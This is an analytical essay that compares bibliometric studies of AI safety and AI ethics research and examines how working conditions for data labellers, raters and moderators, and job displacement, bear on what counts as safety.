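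They sorted these papers into eight types of risk, given here from the most common to the least:

- noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled photographs in the training data
- lack of monitoring, when nobody can tell what a system is doing or why
- system misspecification, when developers misunderstand what a system is for
- lack of control enforcement, when a system's goals differ from what people want
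- unsafe exploration, when a system does damage while learning by trial
- adversarial attacks, when somebody feeds a system inputs designed to fool it
- non-stationary distributions, when conditions change after training
- undesirable behaviour, such as an agent interfering with its own reward signal

The few papers directly about existential risk belong to the last and smallest group. This is good evidence for Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's main conclusion that peer-reviewed safety research up to 2023 was mostly about topics other than existential risk.

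The result is much less useful to an ethics critic. Research on noise and outliers makes a classifier more accurate when its data contain mistakes, and no critic has complained that safety researchers neglect this. None of the eight types is discrimination, labour or the treatment of affected communities. Privacy appears under two of the types and biases appear in the paper's discussion, but neither has a type of its own. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found a broad range of technical problems, which is compatible with the critics' complaint.

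The search terms helped to produce this pattern. In statistics and machine learning, "robust" often describes a method that works despite bad data, so searching for it finds many papers on noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh removed papers whose stated motivation showed no clear need for safe AI, but noise was still the largest group. They had no search term for fairness, bias or labour, so a study of a racist hiring model could be included only if its abstract contained one of the three safety words. They also removed papers about one field of application with no wider lesson for AI safety, which could exclude a study of a particular court or hospital. Critics can't use the missing categories as evidence of neglect, because the search was not designed to find such work.

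Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which terms appear together in titles and abstracts. The largest cluster concerned people, health, society, trust and accountability, and they took this as a sign that human wellbeing is central to the field. But authors use abstracts to explain why their work matters, so an abstract can mention patient safety even when the paper is mostly about the accuracy of a classifier.

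The review of 383 papers left out most preprints, company research and the online forums where some safety researchers discuss their ideas, as its authors acknowledge. Those forums have close ties to the movements most concerned with extinction, so the papers probably understate how much safety researchers think about it.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied the researchers' working relationships. They collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. The 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, were not yet available. They listed 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms by hand and kept the papers that contained at least one. A language model then removed papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442.

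Of the remaining papers, 2,874 contained only safety terms and were labelled safety papers, 2,959 contained only ethics terms and were labelled ethics papers, and 609 contained both and were labelled "mixed". Authors were labelled in the same way, based on the terms in all of their papers together.

The researchers then drew a network linking authors who had written a paper together. Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join two authors of the same kind. Homophily was 83.1%, which they describe as more than four in five collaborations being between authors who work exclusively in one field.

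The network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and Roytburg and Miller class 51% of them as mixed, meaning that they work on both subjects. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that more than four-fifths of the links join people who work on only one.

Part of the explanation is that the label for a single-field author is strict. Someone with ten safety papers and one fairness paper counts as mixed. Among authors with only one paper, 9% are mixed, about the same as the share of mixed papers. Among authors with more than one, 51% are mixed, partly because each additional paper is another chance to use a term from the other list. Some terms also overlap. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a single phrase can make a paper mixed.

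The rest of the explanation comes from the arithmetic. Roytburg and Miller also give homophily for each field: 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are with other ethics researchers. For every 100 links between the fields, these figures imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. The overall share is then:

(277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

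This matches their result exactly and allows for only two kinds of author. They must have either dropped the mixed authors from this calculation or assigned each one to a single field, and they don't explain which. If they dropped them, the figure covers fewer than half the authors in the network and leaves out the people most likely to work across both fields. If they assigned them, a collaboration between two people who both publish on safety and ethics can count as a link within one field. Either way, 83.1% is not the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on one subject.

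The separation is still large among the authors included in the count. If the same numbers of links had formed regardless of field, only about half would have joined two people in the same field.

Their other headline result is weaker. Their abstract says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the figure in their results, 88.1%, is for the top 5% of authors. They paired safety researchers with ethics researchers and found the shortest chain of co-authors joining each pair. If Ann wrote a paper with Ben, and Ben wrote one with Carla, Ben connects Ann to Carla. For 88.1% of the pairs, the chain ran through one of the best-connected 5% of authors.

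As a check, the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors and measured again, which gave 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from how researchers generally collaborate, since a few prolific people connect many others in most fields. The difference was somewhat larger for the top 1% of authors, who carried 58.0% of the chains with the real labels and 52.9% with the shuffled ones.

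They also measured how many pairs of authors could reach each other through at most five links. Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% could, compared with 21.5% expected if the labels were random. The share was 15.0% for two ethics researchers and 23.6% for two safety researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from within ethics. This looks more like a closely connected safety field beside a loosely connected ethics field than like two closed groups.

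The separation matters for problem lists because people who write them may overlook labour or fairness if they rarely work with researchers in those fields. But co-authorship is indirect evidence of this, as Roytburg and Miller accept, because people can read and cite researchers they have never written with. The co-authorship network also can't show which topics were left off a list.

### Harm and race in abstracts

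Silva and Oduro collected 69,344 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, dropped 54 that had no usable abstract, and had a language model use the titles and abstracts to sort the rest into four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. A second model read the 8,374 papers in the ethics and safety classes more closely and kept those in which ethics or safety was the main goal or an equal one. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

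Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in the abstracts of 77.8% of the ethics papers and 11.3% of the safety papers. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them just as a dataset attribute. None of the safety papers named Black communities, compared with 77 of the ethics papers.

Safety and ethics papers also used different evidence. About 94% of safety papers and 69% of ethics papers relied on automated scores. Roughly 10% of ethics papers used data from human participants, compared with 1% of safety papers. Audits and studies of systems in use each made up about 5% of ethics papers and under 1% of safety papers. These figures support the critics' view that safety researchers mostly study models and seldom study what happens to the people around those models.

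For the 11.3% figure, Silva and Oduro told the model not to count catastrophic risk or general references to "harmful content". Suppose a paper describes a way to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas. If the abstract named no other harm, it would not count as mentioning harm to people, even though the purpose of the work is to prevent deaths. The figure measures how often safety papers mention social harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, not whether their authors care about people being hurt.

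The share also varied by subject. It was 2% for interpretability, which is research on what happens inside a model, and 22% for red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Interpretability papers make up a third of the safety group, and a paper on how a network stores facts, for example, may have no particular victim to name.

### How far to trust the labels

A language model did the sorting, so Silva and Oduro had a model from a different developer repeat the work on samples. They report how often the two agreed, and also Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by luck:

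kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the two models agreed no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they agreed perfectly.

| What the models had to decide | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety | 98% | 0.89 |
| Whether ethics or safety is a main concern of the paper | 85% | 0.46 |
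| Whether the abstract mentions harm to people | 85% | 0.70 |
| Whether it names Black communities | 100%, after rounding | 0.91 |

The models agreed equally often on the questions in the two middle rows, but kappa is lower for the "main concern" question because most papers passed that test, which makes agreement by chance more likely. The reported kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement on that question, compared with about 50% on the question about harm. The exact sizes of the ethics and safety groups are therefore less certain than the findings on harm and race.

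One of the two authors also judged 131 cases in which the models disagreed, and agreed with the study's original label in 96 of them. On whether to keep a paper, this author agreed with the original label in only 12 of 30 cases. The other 18 were papers that the first model should have dropped. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so shared mistakes would have gone unnoticed. Even so, a count of zero in 2,182 could miss a substantial body of safety research on Black communities only if the error were large and one-sided.

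### What the definition decided in advance

A bigger difficulty is that Silva and Oduro's rules classify research on social bias in language models as ethics, unless the paper treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. A paper showing that a chatbot writes weaker job references for Black applicants would normally be classified as ethics, so it could not add to the number of safety papers that mention race.

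Silva and Oduro themselves call the finding that race research belongs to ethics "partly true by construction". They rely instead on three measures that they say "do not depend on the class label", though some fit that description better than others.

The number of safety papers that mention race depends on which papers are labeled as safety research. The labeling rules exclude most work on racial bias before the count. Only eight of the remaining 2,182 papers mention race, but because of that exclusion, the count is not an independent test.

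The vocabulary measure is partly independent of how the papers were classified. For each of the 254 papers with race as a substantial subject, the second model recorded whether the abstract described the racial harm in the language of safety, ethics, both or neither. A paper in the ethics class could have received any of these four answers. Only three papers used safety language, alone or with ethics language. However, the model saw each paper's class along with the abstract, which could have influenced its answer. Racial bias is also difficult to describe without the word "bias", which is typical of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro could test whether seeing the class affected the answers by hiding it and running the model again.

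Place of publication is the most independent measure, because labeling a paper doesn't change which conference accepted it. Of the 254 papers, 139 (55%) appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of all the papers in the study. The class labels still had some influence, because Silva and Oduro looked for race only in papers classed as ethics or safety. They may have missed papers in the other two classes, most of which would have appeared at general machine-learning or language conferences. But the concentration at ethics conferences is very probably real, because their share would fall to 25% only if Silva and Oduro had missed about 300 such papers, more than the 254 they found.

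A defender of narrow safety lists can accept this result as ordinary specialisation. The critics therefore also need to argue that this specialisation causes harm because the word "safety" carries authority.

### The same paper under three definitions

The studies seem to disagree mainly because each defined "safety" differently. The table shows how each study's rules would probably classify some typical papers.

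| Subject of the paper | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image classifier that copes with wrongly labelled photographs | Safety | Safety, if it contains a listed term | Reliability |
| A robot that learns cautiously by trial | Safety | Safety | General machine learning |
| How a language model works inside | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| A chatbot that stereotypes Black people | Found only if the abstract uses a safety word | Ethics | Ethics |
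| Interviews with data workers | Found only if the abstract uses a safety word | Ethics, if it contains a listed term | Ethics |

Silva and Oduro measured part of this effect using 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified. They classified 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro classified only 27.3% as safety and most of the rest as reliability or general machine learning.

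Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition because they wanted to know what counts as safety in AI companies' frameworks. They focused on those frameworks because they determine when a company has to act. Their definition is narrower than the 2016 list in one important respect. The cautious robot in the table is an example of safe exploration, one of that list's five problems, but Silva and Oduro treat similar work as general machine learning. Their figures describe research on advanced models, so readers can't apply them directly to the 2016 list or to the 2024 list, which has a heading for bias.

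An older count shows that a broader definition of AI safety can push the result the other way. *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) treats AI ethics and AI policy as branches of AI safety and includes fairness and privacy among the field's technical topics. By this definition, every paper on algorithmic discrimination is a safety paper, so safety research cannot be accused of ignoring the subject. The same research can therefore be counted as covering discrimination or as almost never covering it, depending on how safety is defined.

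The papers' dates also matter. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh stopped searching in November 2023, whereas 85% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's data appeared in 2024 or 2025, after safety research had turned towards chatbots. A 2019 paper on safer robot learning and a 2025 paper on jailbreaks may both be safety research, but they come from quite different periods of the field.

Few peer-reviewed safety papers were about extinction. Safety and ethics researchers mostly wrote papers with colleagues in their own field, and research on advanced models rarely mentioned race. These three main findings are compatible once their definitions and dates are clear.

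### Few papers on catastrophic risk

Silva and Oduro also assigned each safety paper one main subject. Interpretability had 761 papers, red-teaming 422 and alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers want) 398. Together these three subjects made up 72% of the safety papers, which fits neither side's usual account.

Only 28 papers, or 1.3% of the total, covered the subjects most closely connected with catastrophe. Fourteen were on models that scheme or deceive, 11 on tests for dangerous abilities, two on control (limiting the damage that an untrustworthy model can do) and one on biological risk.

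These counts weaken the criticism that safety researchers are preoccupied with imagined disasters, at least when it is aimed at researchers who publish conference papers. They also weaken any defense of the field based on its work on catastrophic risk. The problem lists differ in emphasis from the conferences, since several of the lists feature deception and dangerous abilities prominently.

The count probably understates the effort, though. A paper on reading a model's internal states goes under interpretability even if its authors hope to use the method to catch a deceptive model. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where much of this work appears, so a document like METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack would not count. Some researchers prefer not to publish. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that the Machine Intelligence Research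 Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, had decided to withhold most of its work for security reasons.

The 72% consists largely of general tools that either side could use. Roytburg and Miller suggest that interpretability methods from safety research could support the detailed audits that ethics researchers ask for. For instance, an auditor might use such a method to find out which features of an application led a model to reject it. Counting papers can't show whether anyone does this, because that depends on who has both access to the model and a reason to look.

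### What ethics papers leave out

Ethics papers also have gaps, some of which match those in the safety lists. The table gives selected subjects from Silva and Oduro's 4,226 ethics papers.

| Main subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 949 | 22.5% |
| Fair distribution of jobs, loans and other goods | 883 | 20.9% |
| Stereotypes and social bias | 690 | 16.3% |
| Design with the participation of communities | 94 | 2.2% |
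| Labour and data work | 58 | 1.4% |
| Global South and decolonial perspectives | 42 | 1.0% |
| Environmental and societal impact | 33 | 0.8% |
| Surveillance and policing | 27 | 0.6% |

Data workers and regions outside the West are central to the critique of safety lists, but together they are the main subject of only 100 ethics papers in six years. Machine-learning conferences had hardly any work on these subjects for a machine-learning list to leave out, though a critic can still argue that the list should have included them. The true amount of research is larger than the count, because sociologists and others who do fieldwork with data workers often publish elsewhere, and a paper mainly about bias may also discuss workers.

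The counts for the two fields also can't be compared directly on labour, because Silva and Oduro had no labour category for safety papers. Their figures therefore can't show how many safety researchers have written about it.

Ethics research at the big technical conferences can look much like the other research presented there. At NeurIPS and ICML, almost half the ethics papers were about privacy, often treated as a mathematical problem of training a model without exposing personal records. Participation and accountability were common topics mainly at the specialist ethics conferences.

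For *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Birhane, Ruane and colleagues read the abstract, introduction and conclusion of every paper from the specialist conferences FAccT and AIES between 2018 and 2021, and analysed 526 of them. They assessed whether each paper dealt with an actual application or group of people, how seriously it treated unequal effects, and whether it named those affected.

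About 52% of the papers were concrete in this sense. The others discussed fairness or harm through mathematics, thought experiments or general principles. The researchers found that 40% of the papers did not mention any effect on individuals or groups, and another 31% did so only in passing. Of the papers with a passing mention, 37% named the people affected, compared with 89% of the papers mainly about unequal effects.

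From 2018 to 2021, the share of papers that did not mention effects on people fell from 61% to 29%, and the share that treated unequal effects seriously rose from 12% to 37%. The data end before ChatGPT's release, so they are a poor guide to ethics research today.

Silva and Oduro's result looks more favourable, since they found harm to people mentioned in 77.8% of ethics abstracts. Again, the difference comes largely from which papers each group counted. Birhane and colleagues included every paper the two conferences accepted. Silva and Oduro covered more conferences and later years, but first excluded papers in which ethics was not a main concern.

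Two people independently judged 91% of the papers for Birhane and colleagues and agreed very closely, with kappa values above 0.9. They therefore applied the rules consistently, but some of the rules involve a political judgement. One category, "inadequate", included papers that the annotators considered naive or opposed to equity. One of these was about a project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office that predicted who was likely to be arrested again so that social services could prepare to help. Birhane and colleagues objected that its authors had hardly considered the racial history of American policing. Another reader might accept the objection and still rate the project as a serious attempt to help.

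Birhane and colleagues read most closely the papers that used ProPublica's data on COMPAS, the risk score examined in its *Machine Bias* investigation. Many later researchers used the data as a convenient test for a new fairness formula and tried to make the score fairer without asking how police decide whom to arrest or whether courts should use such scores. Birhane and colleagues also found exceptions, such as a study of racial bias in the arrest records themselves and a toolkit, designed with community organisers, for judging AI systems.

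Critics make the same complaint about the framing of safety lists, so adding fairness to a list would not be enough to satisfy them. A student who looked up research on fairness would find hundreds of papers on how to adjust a defendant's risk score, and far fewer on what happens to the defendant.

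## Data workers and other workers

Evidence about data workers comes mostly from interviews, questionnaires, journalism and the workers' own accounts, and machine-learning conferences publish little of it. This evidence matters to the dispute over safety lists because several methods the lists recommend depend on these workers. For example, a company that wants its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests usually needs people to judge which answers are dangerous.

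### Where people's work enters safety training

Raters supply the judgements for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train a chatbot to behave as its developer wants. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer collects many of these choices and trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

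Developers often fit the reward model with a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

chance that a rater picks A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If raters pick A four times out of five, the reward model learns to score A about 1.39 points above B.

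*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers use a reward model because people cannot rate enough answers. Each human choice therefore affects the scores of many answers that nobody reads. Whom the developer hires also matters. Anthropic's researchers selected people who wrote well, expecting them to be better judges of helpful and harmless answers, but good writers may share tastes that other users do not.

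Other workers label passages as hate speech or sexual abuse, for example, so that a developer can train a filter on them. The filter can block a chatbot's answer before a user sees it, or remove abusive text from a later model's training data.

Red-teaming also relies on people to write prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and then judge the results. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes the mental-health hazards of this work, which requires testers to imagine harm as well as read about it. It recommends routines for stepping out of a role after a session. It also calls for changes by employers, because short contracts, poor health cover and secrecy agreements leave testers with little support.

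After release, moderators check material that users or automatic systems have flagged. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) points out that moderators' decisions on social media also become training data for automatic detection. Much of the testimony from moderators concerns Facebook and TikTok, so it is only indirect evidence about working conditions in chatbot safety.

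### A labelling contract in Kenya

Critics most often cite a case from before ChatGPT's release. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported for TIME that OpenAI began sending passages of text to the outsourcing firm Sama in November 2021. About three dozen workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that their work contributed to a detection tool it later built into ChatGPT.

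Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. Sama disputed parts of the account. In the table, the time per passage is the shift length divided by the number of passages.

| | Perrigo's documents and interviews | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
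| Time per passage | About 2 to 4 minutes | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers had only group sessions | Individual and group sessions at any time |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said this also covered equipment, benefits and supervisors, so the difference between that rate and the workers' wage was not all profit. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental-health care. OpenAI also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that there were limits on their exposure to explicit material.

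The evidence on pay is strong, because it includes payslips and Sama's lowest figure is only 14 cents above Perrigo's. The evidence on psychological harm is narrower, because it comes from four interviews. All four workers said the job had mentally scarred them, and one described recurring visions after reading about sexual abuse. Their accounts show that serious harm was possible under these conditions, but not how many of the three dozen workers suffered it.

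Sama ended all its work for OpenAI in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. It said OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories during a separate project, while OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Ending the work stopped the labellers' exposure to explicit content, but most of them moved to lower-paid work without their monthly bonus of about $70 for handling it, and others lost their jobs. One labeller recalled telling managers that the work had been "a way to provide for our families".

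TIME later profiled Richard Mathenge, who had worked on the OpenAI project and spoke of "serious trauma". In May 2023 he was among 150 African workers who voted to form a union.

### Fieldwork with data workers

Mathenge also co-wrote the study by Pidoux and colleagues, as did four other officers of the African Content Moderators Union. The union worked with academics and a non-profit from August 2024 to March 2025. They mapped 17 outsourcing firms that operate in 43 of Africa's 55 countries and mainly serve North American and European clients. They also collected 81 questionnaire responses, in which workers described short contracts, wages below national averages, routine overwork and psychological stress.

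The union officers used experience from their own jobs to help write the questions, so they could ask about practices an outsider might not know. But the questionnaire also served the union's organising goals, and its officers believe their former employers dismissed them for speaking out. Eighty-one responses can show that similar problems occur at several firms, but they are too few to estimate how common each problem is across 43 countries.

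Pidoux and colleagues add that the workers want better conditions and recognition as skilled staff, and that they do not object to data work itself.

The Data Workers' Inquiry gives workers more control over the research. In *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (2025), Miceli, Dinika and colleagues describe recruiting 25 data workers in ten countries in Europe, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. The project paid each of them €35 an hour to choose a research question and ask co-workers about it. Between 2023 and 2025 the group produced 21 works, including reports, podcasts, comics and films.

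Botlhokwa Ranta, a former moderator at Sama in Nairobi, interviewed migrant women there about gender-based violence and their dependence on work visas. During the project she learned that a group of dismissed migrant workers could not afford to leave Kenya. The organisers helped set up a fund that paid for 11 women to go home. In Germany, three moderators recorded a podcast about their employer, Telus Digital, and its client Meta. They had signed strict secrecy agreements, so the producers distorted their voices.

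Secrecy agreements are one reason to rely on testimony, since a researcher who asked an employer for a random sample of its staff would probably be refused or get very cautious answers. However, the organisers of the Data Workers' Inquiry accepted only people who already belonged to a union, works council or similar group, partly for safety, because such people know how to handle retaliation. The participants were therefore probably more critical of their employers than the average worker. They did not all share the organisers' Marxist politics, though, and one openly supported free-market policies.

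Neither project can show how much psychological harm the work itself causes, because someone with a short contract and large debts may be under severe stress whatever the passages contain. To measure that harm, researchers would need to follow workers from before they started, or compare them with similar workers who label harmless material.

Workers on online platforms have a different set of problems. For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, an eight-month ethnography in Bangladesh, Rahman and Sultana (2025) interviewed 34 people and spent about 60 hours observing training classes. They recruited through flyers, charities and training centres, so their participants were not all activists. Only 15 of the 34 labelled data. The others did jobs such as graphic design, web development and translation, and some did several.

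Many participants saw platform work as a prestigious technology job, but they also reported serious problems:

- Nineteen said that fees and currency charges reduced their earnings, partly because PayPal does not operate in Bangladesh.
- Seventeen described constant pressure to respond to clients, and one said he felt he had to answer any message within an hour.
- Twelve described racial discrimination in pay or treatment. One said that clients offered him $10 for a job that would earn $50 elsewhere.
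- Twelve said that automated systems had penalised or banned them without a proper explanation.

One of the penalised workers was building a chatbot to detect offensive language. When he uploaded a file of offensive phrases to test it, the platform's automated detector flagged his account. He said that any human reviewer would have understood the context.

These numbers count people who raised a subject in an open conversation. A participant who did not mention racial discrimination may still have experienced it, so 12 out of 34 is not a reliable estimate of how common it was. The study is better at explaining how the problems arise. Because it includes designers and programmers, it also shows that many of these problems are common to platform work in general.

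### Official findings and company reforms

Pidoux and colleagues report that moderators are pursuing legal cases against Meta over alleged conditions at contractors such as Sama. They also cite Fairwork, a research project that rates employers but has no legal powers. Fairwork described "a broader culture of fear" at Sama, but also recorded that Sama's managers had engaged with its findings and committed to improvements.

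*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, describes company teams that changed how they pay labellers, offered mental-health support or improved communication between labellers and engineers.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes the policies of the two firms that supplied the raters for its dataset. One, Translated, pays active raters at least their local minimum wage and limits new sign-ups so that people spend less unpaid time looking for tasks. The other, Scale AI, sets pay by skill, project and local living costs, and has staff who review disputes. Workers' experiences may differ from these stated policies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a December 2024 news report about accusations of widespread wage theft at Scale AI.

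### Harm done in making a system safer

The moral argument for putting data labour on a safety list is that harm caused by producing AI is also harm from AI. If a chatbot has a safety problem because it traumatises users, it seems arbitrary to say that trauma among the workers who helped produce it is not a safety problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety already covers both kinds of harm.

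A defender of the existing lists can reply that this is a matter for labour law. An aircraft maker must protect its factory workers, but engineers who study crashes do not have to study factory wages. The argument from production is also hard to limit. Miceli and colleagues extend their concern to data-centre staff and to cobalt miners in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and machine-learning researchers have no particular skill in improving conditions in mines.

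Leaving the protection of data workers to labour law is a problem because the law often does not reach them. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most data workers in the majority world find tasks on global platforms, where they operate as independent "work providers". Rahman and Sultana report that Bangladeshi labour law does not cover online work. When one of their participants took a day off for Eid, a German client accused him of breaking European rules that did not apply to him. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI, which was in the United States, said that its contractor was responsible for pay and care.

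These gaps are a good reason to change the law, but wages are still not a machine-learning problem. The companies that buy data work can act sooner than legislators. Pidoux and colleagues cite research suggesting that conditions at outsourcing firms can improve when clients demand it. A safety team could therefore insist on decent pay in its contracts without doing any new research.

Exposure to disturbing material is different, because it depends partly on technical choices. To build a filter that protects users from abusive text, labellers first have to read such text. Suppose one method needs 50,000 labelled passages and another reaches the same accuracy with 5,000. The second spares people nine-tenths of the reading, but researchers who compared only accuracy would rate the two methods as equal. Researchers could look for methods that need fewer labels, or have a model sort the obvious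 cases so that people read only the doubtful ones. If they used a model this way, they would have to check that the doubtful cases were not the most distressing.

Reducing labellers' exposure to harmful content is ordinary machine-learning research, and labour law can't replace it. A list that recommends filters but omits this exposure leaves out a harm that building them causes. Whether low pay belongs on the list still depends on the definition of AI safety, because a company could halve the exposure and still pay its labellers badly.

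### How working conditions affect the labels

The technical argument is that raters who are rushed, insecurely employed or unrepresentative produce poor labels, and that a chatbot trained on those labels will be less safe. This argument does not depend on whether harm to workers counts as a safety problem.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, reports that workers who fear a client will refuse to pay them tend to suppress their own judgement and guess what the client wants. It also reports that companies that select workers for speed get lower-quality work, and that many labelling tools work best on a desktop computer, which favours richer workers in the global North.

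Carelessness and guessing do different kinds of damage. Suppose attentive raters would choose the safer of two answers 80% of the time, but one rater in five is too rushed to read and clicks at random. Raters as a group then choose the safer answer 74% of the time, and the gap between the answers' reward model scores shrinks from about 1.39 to 1.05. The safer answer still scores higher, and the developer can reduce the remaining uncertainty by collecting more ratings.

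Suppose 60% of raters in a country prefer answer A, but half of all raters ignore their own view and choose B because they think an American client would. Only 30% of the choices go to A. The reward model is then trained to score B higher, and more ratings from the same workforce would make the mistake look more certain. This is the more serious problem for safety training because the data appear consistent.

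The Kenyan project suggests that labellers may have little time for hard cases. At 250 passages a shift, a worker would have had about two minutes for each, and some passages were well over 1,000 words long. One worker came across an explicit story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, and she asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. Perrigo found no reply in the documents. But nobody has published a comparison of these labels with more careful ones, so the case does not show that the filter was worse as a result.

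Platform workers also have reasons to conceal facts that a developer would want to know. One of Rahman and Sultana's participants worked through an American friend's identity and earned far more than he could under his own. A developer who recruited "American" raters on such a platform could unknowingly be collecting Bangladeshi judgements. Another participant sold transcriptions she had made with YouTube's automatic captions, which cut a job of two or three hours to less than half an hour. Neither was rating chatbot answers, but a rater paid by the task has the same incentives.

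A biased reward model is a safety problem whatever its cause, so labour law cannot fully answer the technical argument. But the argument supports better pay less strongly than critics might hope. *The Consensus Trap* also reports that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialised material, apparently because they care about the subject and do not fear losing payment. That favours paying people securely for their time over paying more for each accepted task. A developer could also improve its data by dismissing the slowest or least consistent raters, which would not help those workers.

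### Replacing raters with models

Both arguments would change if models did the rating. To some extent models already do this, because the reward model makes most of the judgements during training. A developer could go further by having a language model choose between answers or label toxic text from the start.

If a model rated the answers, nobody would have to read the worst passages. But the model would have learned its standards from text and earlier human ratings, so it might repeat their mistakes on a larger scale. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, cite research showing that language models misrepresent and flatten identity groups, which they raise as a danger for surveys that use models in place of people. The danger would be equally serious for a developer that wanted ratings from a range of communities.

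Developers who pay for human judgements can also unknowingly receive a language model's judgements instead. A tired rater can paste two answers into a chatbot and quickly return a plausible choice. Both suppliers in *HelpSteer3-Preference* took steps to stop raters from using language models to do the work.

The workers would lose income too, as the Kenyan labellers did when Sama ended its contract. One participant in Rahman and Sultana's study said clients were already turning to automated tools instead of hiring people. Data workers can therefore face poor conditions while training AI systems and later have to compete with those systems for work.

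### Workers whose jobs AI may take

Miceli and colleagues complain that when writers on AI do discuss labour, they usually focus on AI's effect on jobs and overlook the workers who build the systems. Hazra and colleagues focus mainly on jobs. They argue that AI safety researchers concentrate on misuse and existential risk, and that the greatest immediate risk may be the disruption of people's working lives.

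They describe six risks. Companies release poorly tested models and leave society to deal with the consequences, and automation arrives faster than workers can adapt. The profits go mainly to a few firms, while poorer countries come to depend on technology from richer ones. Students and researchers learn less when they rely on a model instead of thinking for themselves, and developers train models on creative work without paying for it.

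Their clearest evidence on jobs comes from online freelancing. After ChatGPT appeared, weekly job posts in fields open to automation, such as writing and coding, fell by 21% compared with posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators were released. Freelancers lost real opportunities, but fewer posts do not necessarily mean higher unemployment, and the data cover only the first generation of these tools. They also cite an estimate that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of American workers, though this may mean that those workers become faster rather than lose their jobs.

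They propose several government measures, including better unemployment insurance, retraining and a duty to disclose training data. They want workers and unions to lobby for their own interests so that AI companies do not write the rules. They also ask researchers to publish data and models, which they expect to increase competition.

Other proposals need technical research, such as watermarking, which puts a hidden signal in AI-generated content so that a detector can identify it. Hazra and colleagues compare the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone might benefit if all companies added watermarks, but a company that did so alone could lose customers if its text seemed less natural. Hazra and colleagues therefore want a law requiring watermarks, as well as better watermarking methods.

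Another is a royalty scheme based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Suppose a model trained only on a novelist's work would earn $60, one trained only on a journalist's would earn $40, and one trained on both would earn $80. The novelist's work would add $60 if it came first and $40 if it came second, so her share is the average, $50. The journalist's is $30. An exact calculation needs a value for every combination of contributors, and 20 contributors form more than a million combinations. Finding a fair approximation that takes little computation is a research problem.

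Hazra and colleagues discuss three objections. Economists point out that markets have adapted before, as when the Industrial Revolution displaced artisans but created new industries. Others believe safety researchers should work only on catastrophic risks because the stakes are highest. A third group prefers technical ways of keeping people in control to labour policies that may soon be out of date.

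The critics answer only the objection about catastrophic risk in detail. They rely on an argument by Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the review of 383 safety papers, that an existential catastrophe could build up gradually as AI damages economic and social structures. On this view, unemployment and inequality could contribute to a disaster without a sudden takeover by machines. Critch and Krueger similarly connected economic displacement to extinction in ARCHES.

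If job losses could lead to catastrophe, they would belong on even a narrow list of safety problems, but the case for this is speculative. Previous economic upheavals caused great suffering without ending civilisation, so somebody would have to show why this one might. Valuing job losses this way also understates the harm Hazra and colleagues want researchers to notice. For example, a translator who can no longer make a living has lost something important even if society remains stable.

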